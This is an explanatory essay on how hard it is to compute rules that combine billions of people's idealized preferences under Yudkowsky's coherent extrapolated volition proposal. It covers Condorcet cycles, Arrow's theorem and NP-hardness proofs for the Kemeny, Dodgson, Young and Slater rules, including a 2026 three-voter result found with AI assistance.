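# The Computational Complexity of Combining Billions of Idealized Preferences

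## What has to be combined, and what would make the combining feasible?

Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal for what an extremely capable artificial intelligence (AI) should try to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI safety, proposed it in 2004. The machine would work out what human beings would want under better conditions and act on that, rather than on its programmers' own moral principles. A person's *extrapolated volition* is what that person would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the person they wished to be. At some point, the machine would have to combine billions of people's volitions into one output.

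Combining preferences is the subject of social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into a collective decision, which took shape in eighteenth-century France. Since the early 2000s, researchers in a branch called computational social choice have studied how much computation different procedures need. Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues (2016) point out in *Handbook of Computational Social Choice* that nobody would accept a voting rule that needs years to produce a winner, however fair it is. Combining billions of extrapolated volitions raises the same kind of question, which is whether any acceptable rule could finish the computation in a reasonable time.

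### What Yudkowsky's text settles and what it leaves open

The simplest case in Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) involves one person, Fred, and two boxes. Fred wants a diamond and picks box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition.

For humanity as a whole, Yudkowsky wants the volitions to yield a "single final output decision". He calls the agreement that the machine would act on *coherence*. Coherence increases as more people actively agree, and as they hold their wishes with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy. It decreases as more people actively disagree, though muddled (self-contradictory) opposition counts for less. He says this is not a simple majority vote, since a minor, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, unmuddled preference of 10%. Out of caution, he would also require more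 consensus to steer humanity into a narrow range of futures than to keep it out of one.

None of this amounts to a rule that a programmer could write down. Suppose strength multiplies numbers. If the 10% feel five times as strongly as the 60%, they lose by 50 to 60; at seven times, they win by 70 to 60. The outcome depends on the multiplier, and Yudkowsky gives no way of setting it. In the same document, he demoted these remarks to "auxiliary dynamics" that might or might not appear in the first version of the system. Six years later Tarleton (2010), in a paper also called *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, still described parts of the proposal as underspecified. A later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, comes closer to a procedure, though it is still far from an algorithm. It suggests a "parliamentary model", in which a minority can use most of its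 limited influence on the few questions it cares about.

Yudkowsky is firmer that the machine "does not guess" where the volitions are too chaotic. It leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or shuts down in an orderly way. It may conclude that humanity wants nothing coherent on a question. In an example on Arbital, nearly everyone wants not to die at the hands of a runaway AI but people differ over pizza toppings, so the machine should prevent the deaths and leave the toppings alone. Yudkowsky also guesses that the machine should *satisfice*, or settle for an option that is good enough, which can take far less computation than finding the best option and proving it best.

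The amount of computation also depends on the form of the output, which the text doesn't specify. The machine might need one choice from a list, or a full ranking that includes fallback options. It might need a small set of universal background rules, which is what Yudkowsky imagines for a pleasant future to live in. Or it might need a utility function, which assigns each alternative a number measuring how good it is. Let *m* be the number of alternatives, or of candidate rules when the output is a set of rules. For a given *m*, the number of possible outputs varies enormously between these forms.

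| Form of the output | Possible outputs, m = 10 | Possible outputs, m = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| One choice | 10 | 30 |
| A set of rules, of any size | 1,024 | about 1.07 billion |
| A full ranking without ties | 3,628,800 | about 2.7 × 10³² |
| A utility function | unlimited | unlimited |

Someone has to extrapolate the volitions before combining them, and the extrapolation may well be the harder job, although Yudkowsky suggests that a population's agreement might be easier to predict than one person's volition. To study the combining alone, we assume the extrapolation is finished and correct, so a complete list of what each person would want is already in the computer's memory. Social choice theorists call such a list of rankings or utilities a *profile*, and they call a procedure that turns a profile into an output an *aggregation rule*.

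In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2020) argues that anyone who wants an AI to follow society's views faces three decisions. *Standing* is whose views count; infants, future generations, animals and AIs are all contested cases. *Measurement* is how to find out what those views are, and *aggregation* is how to combine them. Assuming a fixed list of people settles standing, and assuming their preferences have already been extrapolated settles measurement, so only aggregation remains.

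Seth Baum thinks the designers could not leave the choice of aggregation rule to the machine as well, since whatever process it used to pick a rule would already embody one. He compares this to women's suffrage, which in the United States and elsewhere began with a vote among men. Yudkowsky hopes that his system would rewrite itself once it knew what people wanted. This weakens Baum's point but does not remove it, because Yudkowsky also says the first version has to be "well-defined in an engineering sense", so it must already use some aggregation rule. The problem is not limited to Yudkowsky's proposal. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik observe that research on aligning AI with human values tends to rely on some form of social aggregation, often without making it explicit.

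### Seven people and three alternatives

A very small profile already shows why the choice of rule is awkward. Seven people rank three alternatives, A, B and C:

| Number of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

The obvious approach is to compare the alternatives two at a time by majority, but this does not always give a consistent order. A stands above B in the first and third rows, so A beats B by 5 to 2. B stands above C in the first and second rows, so B beats C by 5 to 2. These two results imply the order A, B, C, but C stands above A in the second and third rows and beats it by 4 to 3.

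So a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. This is a *Condorcet cycle*, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785. Whatever the machine picks, a majority would rather have something else. If it picks A, four of the seven prefer C; if it picks B, five prefer A; if it picks C, five prefer B. The cycle remains with seven billion people in the same proportions, because every count is multiplied by a billion.

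Each of the seven people in this profile has a consistent ranking, and the cycle appears only when someone combines the rankings. Making each person wiser and more consistent would not remove the cycle unless it also changed what some of them prefer. Yudkowsky expects that it often would, since much disagreement comes from factual mistakes or poor reasoning. If just one of the two people in the second row came on reflection to rank A above C, the 4 to 3 majority for C over A would flip, and A would beat both rivals. In the larger population, slightly more than half a billion people would have to change their minds in the same way. Whether or not that happens, an aggregation rule has to return something, even if only a refusal.

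Baum uses a three-person version of the cycle to make this point about extrapolated volition. He notes that one way out is to count how strongly people prefer one alternative to another, as Yudkowsky already hints with his figures of 60% and 10%. The machine would then need more than rankings, including a scale for comparing different people's strength of preference. Other solutions use only rankings, such as the Kemeny rule, which breaks the cycle by choosing the ranking that disagrees least with people's own.

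### What "feasible" means

Counting majorities takes little computation. With *m* alternatives there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and for each pair the computer looks once at each person's ranking, so *n* people require n × m(m − 1)/2 looks. That is 21 looks for the seven people above, and 315 billion for seven billion people and ten alternatives. At a billion looks a second, the larger job takes a little over five minutes. Doubling the number of people doubles the work, and doubling the number of alternatives roughly quadruples it. A method runs in *polynomial time* if its running time stays below some fixed power of the size of the input, and computer scientists usually define "tractable" this way.

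Suppose a rule requires the best ranking by some standard, and the only known method is to check every ranking. Twenty alternatives have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rankings, so checking a billion per second would take 77 years. With twenty-one alternatives, it would take about 1,600 years.

A problem with a huge number of possible outputs can still be easy if there is a shortcut for finding the right one. Under the Borda rule, which the French engineer Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in 1770, each person gives an alternative one point for every alternative ranked below it. In the seven-person profile, A gets 8 points, B gets 7 and C gets 6, so the collective ranking is A, B, C. With twenty alternatives, a computer adds up twenty totals and sorts them, without checking each of the 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible rankings.

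In *On the computational complexity of ethics* (2024), the philosopher Jakob Stenseke proposes to study ethical theories in general by asking how much computation they require. He introduces the idea with a salad bar. If each ingredient has its own taste value, a diner can choose a good salad by looking at each ingredient once. If the taste depends on how the ingredients combine, 30 ingredients make about 1.07 billion possible salads, and a diner who imagines one a second needs 34 years. A set of background rules for human life could easily be like the second case, since two rules that are each harmless may be dreadful together. Stenseke examines consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, finds intractable problems in all of them, and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. He concentrates on exact solutions, however, and grants that many problems with no tractable exact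 method have a tractable approximate one.

For most of these problems, nobody can strictly prove that no shortcut exists, so researchers usually compare them with other problems instead. The class *P* contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can decide in polynomial time. The class *NP* contains those whose "yes" answers come with evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. Ya Libnan's *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026) gives the example of a Sudoku, which may take an hour to solve but only seconds to check. Another example is whether some round trip through a list of towns is shorter than 1,000 kilometres. Anyone who has such a route can prove it by adding up the distances, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

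A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every problem in NP. Such a method exists only if P equals NP. Most computer scientists believe that the two differ, but the question is still open as of December 2026. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic announced refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP about how long such problems must take to solve. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* explains that those results do not settle whether P equals NP. Even a proof that P equals NP might not help in practice, as Ya Libnan notes, because the method it supplied could still be too slow to use.

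A polynomial running time can still be slow. With a thousand alternatives, for example, a running time of m¹⁰ comes to 10³⁰ steps. NP-hardness concerns the *worst case*. If a rule is NP-hard, then no method is both correct and fast on every profile, unless P equals NP. Many profiles may still be easy. If all seven people rank A, B, C, almost any sensible rule returns that ranking, and a computer that checks for unanimity first will find it at once. A hardness proof therefore doesn't establish whether the extrapolated volitions of humanity would form an easy profile or a hard one.

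### Impossible is not the same as intractable

The best-known negative result about combining preferences holds no matter how much computing time is available. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn every possible combination of individual rankings into one collective ranking, with ties allowed. He required that if everyone prefers one alternative to another, the collective ranking must place the first above the second. He also required that the collective order of two alternatives depend only on how people rank those two. Arrow proved that with three or more alternatives, the only rules that meet both conditions are dictatorships, in which the collective ranking copies every strict preference of one fixed person.

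In outline, the proof in Brandt and colleagues relies on decisive groups, whose members can settle the collective order of any two alternatives by agreeing on it. By the first condition, the whole population is decisive. Any decisive group of two or more people splits into two parts, one of which is decisive alone, so repeatedly splitting the decisive part leaves a single decisive person. The argument works for any finite population, whether seven people or seven billion, and a faster computer doesn't change the result.

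Arrow's theorem covers only rules that always return a complete ranking, so Yudkowsky's machine partly escapes it because it can leave pairs unranked. Suppose the machine ranks one alternative above another only when everyone agrees. That rule meets both conditions, has no dictator and is trivial to compute. But it ranks nothing in the seven-person profile, because no two alternatives are in the same order in all seven rankings. If agreement among five of the seven is enough, the machine ranks A over B and B over C but leaves A and C unranked. If it then infers that A is better than C, it overrides the four people who prefer C to A.

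Intractability is a different complaint, about a rule that has already been chosen. The rule may define an answer for every profile, but that answer may be hard to compute. Charles Dodgson, the mathematician who wrote as Lewis Carroll, suggested one such rule. It elects the alternative that needs the fewest swaps of adjacent alternatives in people's rankings to beat every rival by a majority. In the seven-person profile, A needs one swap while B and C need two each, so A wins. For larger profiles, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) proved in *Voting schemes for which it can be difficult to tell who won* that it is NP-hard to determine whether a given candidate has won. Bartholdi notes on Georgia Tech's *Voting and social choice* page that a winner's term of office might therefore run out before anyone could establish who the winner was.

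The same paper also suggests a class of "impracticality theorems", which would show that every fair voting scheme needs excessive computation in the worst case. Such theorems would bring the two kinds of bad news together, but whether they hold depends heavily on how "fair" is defined. The Borda rule needs only addition and sorting, so any definition that supports such a theorem has to exclude it.

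## Why are some aggregation rules hard to compute?

The Borda rule is easy to compute because it scores each alternative separately and then sorts the scores. Other rules evaluate a whole ranking at once, or a whole set of changes to people's rankings, and there may be no way to build the best one by choosing its parts one at a time. The mathematician John Kemeny proposed the best-studied of these rules in 1959.

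### The Kemeny rule

To find the cost of a possible collective ranking, take each pair of alternatives and count the people who rank that pair the other way round. The sum over all pairs is the ranking's cost, and a *Kemeny ranking* is one with the lowest cost. In the seven-person profile, five people prefer A to B, five prefer B to C, and four prefer C to A. The six possible rankings therefore cost:

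| Collective ranking | People who disagree on A and B | On B and C | On A and C | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| B, C, A | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 5 | 4 | 11 |
| B, A, C | 5 | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| C, B, A | 5 | 5 | 3 | 13 |

The ranking A, B, C wins. It goes against the narrowest of the three majorities, the four people who prefer C to A. When one alternative beats every other by a majority, the Kemeny ranking puts it first, because moving it to the top from any lower place reduces the number of pairwise disagreements with voters.

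Anyone can check six rankings by hand, but checking every ranking is already hopeless with twenty or thirty alternatives.

A better method works with sets of alternatives. The order of the alternatives in the top places doesn't affect how many disagreements they cause with the alternatives below them. So for each set, the computer needs to store only the order with the fewest disagreements, and it can work up from small sets to large ones. In the seven-person profile, the best orders for the three pairs are A, B with two disagreements; B, C with two; and C, A with three. Putting C below A and B adds six disagreements, because four people prefer C to A and two prefer C to B, for a total of eight. Putting A or B last gives a total of ten. The Kemeny ranking is therefore A, B, C, and the computer has found it without scoring the other three of the six possible rankings.

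This technique is called dynamic programming, and its running time depends mainly on the number of sets, which is 2ᵐ. Thirty alternatives have about 1.07 billion sets. At thirty steps per set, a computer doing a billion steps a second finishes in about half a minute. A hundred alternatives have about 1.3 × 10³⁰ sets. Even if the computer handled a billion sets a second, it would need 40 trillion years, nearly three thousand times the age of the universe. Each extra alternative doubles the number of sets, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more alternatives in the same time.

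### Turning majorities into a graph

One method being slow doesn't prove that all methods are slow. The proof for the Kemeny rule starts with a graph of the majorities. Each alternative is a dot, and each pair of dots is joined by an arrow from the alternative that the majority prefers to the other one. The arrow's label is the margin, which is the size of the larger side minus the size of the smaller. In the seven-person profile, the arrows from A to B and from B to C have margin 3, and the arrow from C to A has margin 1.

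A collective ranking disagrees with the smaller side when it follows an arrow and with the larger side when it reverses one, and the margin is the difference between the two sides. A ranking's total disagreement is therefore the sum of all the smaller sides, which is the same for every ranking, plus the margins of the arrows it reverses. In the seven-person profile, the smaller sides add up to 2 + 2 + 3 = 7. The ranking A, B, C reverses only the arrow from C to A, which has margin 1, so its total disagreement is 8. The ranking C, B, A reverses both arrows with margin 3, so its total disagreement is 13.

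A ranking can follow every arrow only if the arrows contain no cycle. Finding a Kemeny ranking therefore means finding the set of arrows with the smallest total weight whose reversal removes all the cycles. Graph theorists call this the *minimum feedback arc set* problem, where an arc is an arrow.

In 1972 Richard Karp proved that it is hard to find the fewest arrows whose removal breaks every cycle, by translating another problem, vertex cover, into it. Vertex cover asks for the fewest towns on a map such that every road has a chosen town at one end or the other. Karp's construction, which Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra (2021) use in *Kemeny Consensus Complexity*, replaces each town with an entrance, an exit and an arrow from the entrance to the exit. For each road, it adds an arrow from each town's exit to the other town's entrance, which creates a cycle through both towns. Any cycle that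 uses a road arrow out of a town must also use the arrow inside that town, so cutting the inside arrow breaks all the same cycles. The smallest number of arrows that breaks every cycle is therefore the smallest number of towns that covers every road. A fast way to find that number would also give a fast way to solve vertex cover, and with it every problem in NP.

This doesn't yet prove that the Kemeny rule is hard. The graphs that come from people's rankings might all have been easy ones. In 1953 David McGarvey closed that gap by showing that every pattern of arrows comes from some profile. To create an arrow from A to B when the other alternatives are C, D and E, add two people:

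- one who ranks A, B, C, D, E;
- one who ranks E, D, C, A, B.

The two people agree that A is better than B and disagree about every other pair, so they add 2 to the margin of A over B and leave the other margins unchanged. Adding two such people for each arrow can produce any graph whose arrows all have margin 2. Bernard Debord extended this result in 1987 to arrows with different margins, as long as they are all even or all odd. This condition is necessary because each margin equals the number of people minus twice the number on the smaller side, so the margins are all odd when the number of people is odd and all even when it is even.

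A computer can quickly turn a map into the graph and then the profile, and a Kemeny ranking of that profile would give the smallest set of towns. Bartholdi and colleagues used the link to feedback arc sets to prove the Kemeny rule NP-hard in the same 1989 paper as their result on Dodgson's rule.

### How few people it takes

McGarvey's construction can need a lot of people, up to 9,900 for a hundred alternatives. Later constructions need fewer, but the number still has to grow with the number of alternatives. Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues (2017) explain in *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* that no fixed number of people can produce every majority pattern. Three people, for example, can't produce every pattern on eight alternatives. So the 1989 proof left open whether the Kemeny rule is hard to compute only when there are many people.

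Finding a Kemeny ranking for two people is easy. Any collective ranking disagrees with one of them on each pair they dispute, and either person's own ranking matches both of them on every pair they agree on, so both of their rankings are Kemeny rankings.

The rule is already NP-hard for four people. Dwork, Kumar and colleagues (2001) proved this in *Rank Aggregation Methods for the Web*, a paper about merging the results of several search engines, where a few rankings cover a great many pages. Other researchers later repaired a small error in the proof, and Bachmeier and colleagues found a short version. The proof starts with any graph and puts a new alternative in the middle of each arrow, so that an arrow from A to B becomes one from A to the new alternative and another from there to B. Cutting either half breaks the same cycles as cutting the original arrow, so the problem is exactly as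 hard as before. Two people can then produce all the first halves and two more all the second halves, however large the graph is.

That trick leaves many pairs tied, which can't happen with an odd number of people. Every pair then has an arrow, and these graphs, called tournaments, were much harder to handle. Whether the feedback arc set problem is NP-hard on tournaments was an open question from 1992 until the mid-2000s. *Computing Slater Rankings Using Similarities Among Candidates* (Conitzer, 2005) gave the first direct proof, and Bachmeier and colleagues then showed that seven people can produce the tournaments used in a slightly altered version of that proof. Adding two people with exactly opposite rankings changes no margin, so hardness for seven carries over to every larger odd number, which left only three and five unresolved.

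In July 2026 Peters (2026) settled both in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, answering a question Dwork and colleagues had asked 25 years earlier. Madarasi (2026) independently proved the same result in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*. The Kemeny rule is therefore easy to compute for one or two people and NP-hard for every fixed number of three or more.

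### How the proof for three people works

Peters starts from the maximum cut problem. Given a network of points joined by links, the task is to put each point on the left or the right so that as many links as possible connect the two sides. This problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is both NP-hard and in NP. Peters turns any network into three rankings, and anyone with a Kemeny ranking of the three could read off the best division.

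Each point of the network becomes six blocks, A to F, each containing a large number M of alternatives. All the alternatives in a block have the same majority result against any given alternative outside it. Conitzer had shown that there is always an optimal ranking that keeps such a block together. If other alternatives separate two parts of the block, at least half of them beat the block or at least half lose to it, so one part can move past them to join the other without making the ranking worse.

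The three people rank the six blocks like this:

| Person | Order of the blocks |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, E, F, B, C, D |
| 2 | B, D, F, A, C, E |
| 3 | C, D, E, A, B, F |

Every pair of blocks splits two to one. In general the earlier letter wins, but D beats A, E beats B and F beats C. Among the resulting cycles are D–A–B, E–B–C and F–C–D, which have no arrow in common. A ranking must reverse at least one arrow in each of them, so it reverses at least three. Out of the 720 possible orders of the blocks, exactly two reverse only three arrows:

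- A, B, C, D, E, F, which stands for putting the point on the left;
- D, A, E, B, F, C, which stands for putting it on the right.

Reversing a fourth arrow between blocks would add M² to the penalty, since each block holds M alternatives. Peters makes M so large that no reduction elsewhere could offset this. In an optimal ranking, every point of the network is therefore clearly on the left or clearly on the right.

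Next, the construction has to reward cuts. For every link, Peters adds two single alternatives, which I will call a left marker and a right marker.

The left marker loses to block A of the link's first point and beats that point's other five blocks. If the point is on the left, its blocks are in the order A, B, C, D, E, F, and the marker fits just below A without reversing any of these results. If the point is on the right, the order is D, A, E, B, F, C, and every position reverses at least one result. Placing the marker above A reverses its loss to A, while placing it below A also puts it below D and reverses its win over D. Either way, the penalty goes up by M.

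At the link's second point, the left marker beats only block F, so again it fits without penalty if the point is on the left and adds a penalty of M if the point is on the right. Its majorities against all the other points add the same penalty at either of these two positions and a higher one anywhere else. The left marker therefore avoids the penalty of M whenever at least one end of the link is on the left, and the right marker avoids it whenever at least one end is on the right. This penalty is avoided once for a link with both ends on the same side and twice for a link that crosses. The arrows between markers can't change this, because their penalties total less than M. The ranking with the lowest total penalty therefore cuts as many links as possible.

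The construction produces enormous profiles, with more than 800 million alternatives for a network of ten points. The proof still holds because this number grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. But the proof concerns how the work grows as the number of alternatives increases, so it doesn't show that combining preferences over ten or twenty alternatives is hard, even for billions of people.

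An AI model found the reduction. Peters had been asking language models for some time to prove hardness for five people, with little success. He then gave GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model run in a mode that uses many subagents, the papers by Conitzer and by Bachmeier and colleagues, and warned it about an approach he considered a dead end. After working without human help for about six hours and 45 minutes, it produced a correct but complicated proof for five people. That proof used 26 alternatives, while the final version has six blocks. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, made little progress on the three-person case but left notes and scripts. Given those notes and the five-person proof, GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found a proof for three people in roughly four hours.

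Peters says his main mathematical contribution was simplifying the result. He wrote the paper himself because he finds current models very bad at explaining their thinking to people. With help from Claude models, he also formalized the correctness of the reduction in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

Madarasi had essentially finished his own manuscript when Peters's paper appeared. Like Peters, he starts from maximum cut and represents each side of the cut by one of two orders of six blocks, but he adds six more blocks of padding for each point. In both papers' hard profiles, people split exactly two to one on every pair of alternatives. Madarasi also proves that the problem is no longer hard when every majority includes more than two thirds of the people.

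### Three other hard rules

The Dodgson rule counts swaps of adjacent alternatives in people's rankings. The *Young rule*, which H. Peyton Young proposed in 1977, is similar but removes people instead of editing their rankings. It elects the alternative that needs the fewest removals to beat every rival. The *Slater rule* simplifies the Kemeny rule by counting a majority of one person the same as a majority of a billion. It finds the ranking that reverses the fewest majorities and elects the alternative at the top.

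The seven-person profile gives these scores, with low scores winning:

| Rule | What it counts | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodgson | Swaps needed to beat every rival | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Young | People to remove before it beats every rival | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Slater | Majorities reversed by the best ranking with it on top | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kemeny | Cost of the best ranking with it on top | 8 | 10 | 10 |

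The Slater rule ties the three alternatives, because breaking the cycle at any point reverses one majority. The Kemeny rule also takes the size of each majority into account, so it breaks the cycle by reversing the narrowest one.

Slater rankings are hard to compute for the same reason as Kemeny rankings. The two rules choose the same rankings when every margin is 1, as in the three-person constructions, so the proofs that use those constructions also apply to the Slater rule.

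The Dodgson rule is hard to compute because it is hard to decide whose rankings to change. Suppose X needs one more supporter against each of 300 rivals, and 100 more against another rival, Z. Each swap wins X one supporter against one rival, so X needs at least 400 swaps. Suppose also that the only useful swaps are in rankings that place Z first, then three of the 300 rivals, then X. To gain 100 supporters against Z, X has to move past all three rivals and Z in 100 of these rankings, which takes 400 swaps. Those swaps are enough only if the 100 trios of rivals include each of the 300 exactly once. Deciding whether such a collection of trios exists is an NP-complete problem called exact cover by three-sets. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2006) note in *A Richer Understanding of the Complexity of Election Systems* that Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick reduced this problem to the Dodgson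 rule.

The Young rule leads to a similar puzzle about which people to keep. *Exact Complexity of the Winner Problem for Young Elections* (Rothe, Spakowski and Vogel, 2001) constructs an election in which many people each rank a different set of rivals above X. The other rankings give X such narrow margins that X no longer beats a rival if two of these people stay and both rank that rival above X. For X to beat every rival, the sets of those who stay therefore can't overlap. Keeping as many people as possible means finding the largest collection of non-overlapping sets, which is the NP-hard problem of set packing.

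The Dodgson and Young rules are hard to compute partly because people come in whole numbers. Suppose we copy everyone in the profile many times and divide each alternative's score by the number of copies. This average approaches a limit as the number of copies grows. Electing the alternative with the best limit gives a slightly different rule, because copying everyone can change who wins under the original. Rothe and colleagues show that a computer can find the winner under this version of the Dodgson rule in polynomial time by linear programming, a standard method for optimizing quantities that can take fractional values. Young had already shown the same for his own rule. Copying everyone doesn't make the Kemeny rule easier to compute. It multiplies every ranking's total disagreement with people's preferences by the same factor, so the ranking with the least disagreement stays the same and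 is just as hard to find.

The rules also differ in how hard they are to compute when there are few people. Faliszewski and colleagues report that Dodgson winners are easy to determine when the number of people is bounded, whereas Kemeny rankings are hard to compute even with three people.

### Deciding who has won

It may be enough to know which alternative comes first, not the full ranking, but finding it seems to be even harder than the problems in NP. To show that A has a Dodgson score of at most 5, someone can list five swaps that anyone can check. To show that A has won, they must also show that no rival has a lower score, and there is no obvious short proof of that.

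Complexity theorists describe such problems with an *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers any question in NP in a single step. To find Dodgson winners, a computer could ask the oracle whether A's score is at most 0, at most 1, at most 2 and so on, and ask the same about every rival. Each candidate's score is the lowest number for which the answer is yes, and the computer then compares the scores. None of these questions depends on the answer to another, so the computer can send them all at once. *Parallel access to NP* is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time with one such batch of questions.

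Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe proved in *Exact Analysis of Dodgson Elections* that deciding whether an alternative is a Dodgson winner is complete for this class, meaning that the problem belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it. Rothe and colleagues proved the same for the Young rule, and Edith Hemaspaandra, Spakowski and Vogel proved it for the Kemeny rule in 2005. The result for the Slater rule did not come until 2021, when Lampis proved it in *Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP* and showed that it holds even with only seven people's preferences. Madarasi has since lowered the number to three for both Kemeny and Slater winners.

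If parallel access to NP were no more powerful than NP itself, the polynomial hierarchy, an infinite series of complexity classes, would shrink to NP. Most experts doubt that this is the case. Faliszewski and colleagues concluded in 2006 that the Dodgson, Kemeny and Young rules were unlikely to be useful in practice.

The complexity class alone doesn't seem to justify so strong a conclusion, because most of the difficulty is already present in answering a single NP question. The computer can ask its questions one after another instead of in a batch, halving the range of possible scores each time. With seven billion people and thirty alternatives, a Kemeny ranking's score, its total number of pairwise disagreements with the voters, is at most about three trillion, so 42 questions are enough to find the lowest score exactly. One more question settles whether some ranking with that score puts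 A first. Anyone who could answer NP questions quickly would therefore need only a few dozen answers, and if P equals NP, these problems are all in P as well.

### Checking an answer

Suppose a machine outputs a ranking as the Kemeny ranking of everyone's extrapolated volitions, meaning one with the fewest total pairwise disagreements with them. Counting those disagreements is easy, and a single ranking with fewer would prove the output wrong. But to confirm that the output is right, a checker has to rule out every alternative ranking, and it isn't clear what evidence the machine could provide to prove this.

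The class *coNP*, the counterpart of NP, contains the problems whose "no" answers come with evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra proved that recognizing a Kemeny ranking is *coNP-complete*, which means it is as hard as any problem in that class. This confirmed Olivier Hudry's 2013 conjecture. Their proof follows the same chain as before, from towns and roads to cycles to people's rankings, but starts from the question of whether a given set of towns is the smallest possible. Madarasi shows that recognition remains coNP-complete with only three people.

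Therefore, no polynomial-time method can check every proposed Kemeny ranking unless P equals NP. There is also no general form of short, easily checked proof that a ranking is optimal unless NP equals coNP. Most complexity theorists doubt both equalities. A very powerful computer might find an optimal ranking and still have no short proof to give the people whose idealized preferences it had combined.

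Some profiles do have such evidence. In the seven-person profile, every ranking has at least 7 pairwise disagreements with the people's preferences, the sum of the smaller sides. The three majorities form a cycle, so every ranking also reverses at least one of them, which adds at least 1 disagreement because the narrowest margin is 1. Every ranking therefore has at least 8 disagreements, and A, B, C has exactly 8. The same kind of argument works for larger profiles when someone can find enough separate cycles to account for all the proposed ranking's disagreements above the fixed amount. In other profiles, the cycles overlap so that separate cycles account for only some of those disagreements, and the checker still doesn't know whether a ranking with fewer exists.

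## What does a population of billions add to the cost?

The work of finding a Kemeny ranking grows very rapidly with the number of alternatives, *m*, but much more slowly with the number of people, *n*. A computer has to read all 8.2 billion rankings at least once, though for many rules it can then discard them and keep a short summary.

### Counting the pairs

The summary is a table that gives, for each pair of alternatives, the number of people who prefer the first to the second. This table is enough to apply the Kemeny, Slater and Borda rules. It works for Borda because an alternative's Borda score is the number of times someone prefers it to a rival. In the seven-person profile, five people prefer A to B and three prefer A to C, so A's Borda score is 8.

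With 1,000 alternatives, the table covers 499,500 pairs. Each count fits in 33 bits, so the table takes up about two megabytes, while the rankings of 8.2 billion people take up about ten terabytes. A country of 8.2 million people would need a table with the same number of entries.

Filling in the table takes 8.2 billion × 499,500 comparisons, or about 4 × 10¹⁵. At a billion comparisons a second, one processor would take 47 days. Ten thousand such processors, each handling an equal share of the people, would take about seven minutes. They would then add their tables together.

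In *Winner Determination in Huge Elections with MapReduce*, Csar, Lackner and colleagues (2017) showed how to distribute the tally using MapReduce, Google's framework for splitting large jobs among many machines. Some machines read the rankings and, for each person and each pair of alternatives, send +1 or −1 to the machine responsible for that pair, which adds up what it receives. One round is enough, however many people there are. Their experiments tested a later step, computing the Schwartz set, a group of winners defined by chains of majorities, from random majority graphs with 1,000 to 7,000 alternatives. This took under 20 minutes with 128 worker machines. They did not tally billions of rankings, so the seven minutes above is only a calculation.

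The next table compares the tally with the search for a Kemeny ranking by dynamic programming, on one processor that does a billion steps a second.

| Alternatives | Tally for 8.2 billion people | Search for a Kemeny ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 minutes | 10 microseconds |
| 30 | 1 hour | half a minute |
| 100 | 11 hours | over 40 trillion years |
| 1,000 | 47 days | over 10²⁸⁴ years |

Doubling the population doubles each running time in the middle column. It hardly affects the last column, because the search uses the same table with slightly longer numbers.

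The Schulze method, which compares alternatives by the strength of the chains of majorities between them, also needs only the table. *Computing the Schulze Method for Large-Scale Preference Data Sets* (Csar, Lackner and Pichler, 2025) gives its running time as proportional to nm² + m³ for n people and m alternatives, where nm² is the tally and m³ is the remaining work. With 1,000 alternatives and 8.2 billion people, the tally term is about eight million times larger, but the tally is very easy to divide among machines. The paper's parallel program did the remaining work for up to 18,400 alternatives in minutes.

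A large population makes more patterns of majorities possible. McGarvey's construction uses two people for each pair of alternatives, so 8.2 billion people can produce any pattern of majorities on up to about 90,000 alternatives. A small population rules out some of these patterns, but Peters and Madarasi proved in 2026 that the Kemeny rule is NP-hard even with three people.

Some rules can't be computed from the pairwise table alone. Under the *plurality rule*, the alternative with the most first places wins. Suppose one person ranks A, B, C and another ranks C, B, A. Every pair is tied, and A and C tie for the win. If the two rankings are B, A, C and C, A, B, every pair is still tied, but B and C tie for the win. The pairwise table is the same in both cases, although the plurality winners differ. Finding them requires a separate count of first places, which has only *m* entries.

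The single transferable vote (STV) eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places, moves its votes to those people's next choices and counts again, until one alternative remains. With 1,000 alternatives, this takes 999 rounds, and each depends on the one before. Csar, Lackner and colleagues proved that finding an STV winner is *P-complete*, which means that adding processors probably can't speed it up greatly. They also showed that this limit comes from the number of alternatives rather than the number of people, since many machines can count different people's votes at once within each round.

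### Listing rankings instead of people

A computer can also shorten the profile by listing each distinct ranking once, with the number of people who hold it. The three-row table of the seven-person profile has this form. With five alternatives there are only 120 possible rankings, so 120 counts describe the rankings of the whole population. With thirteen there are about 6.2 billion, still fewer than the number of people. With fourteen there are about 87 billion, so everyone could have a different ranking.

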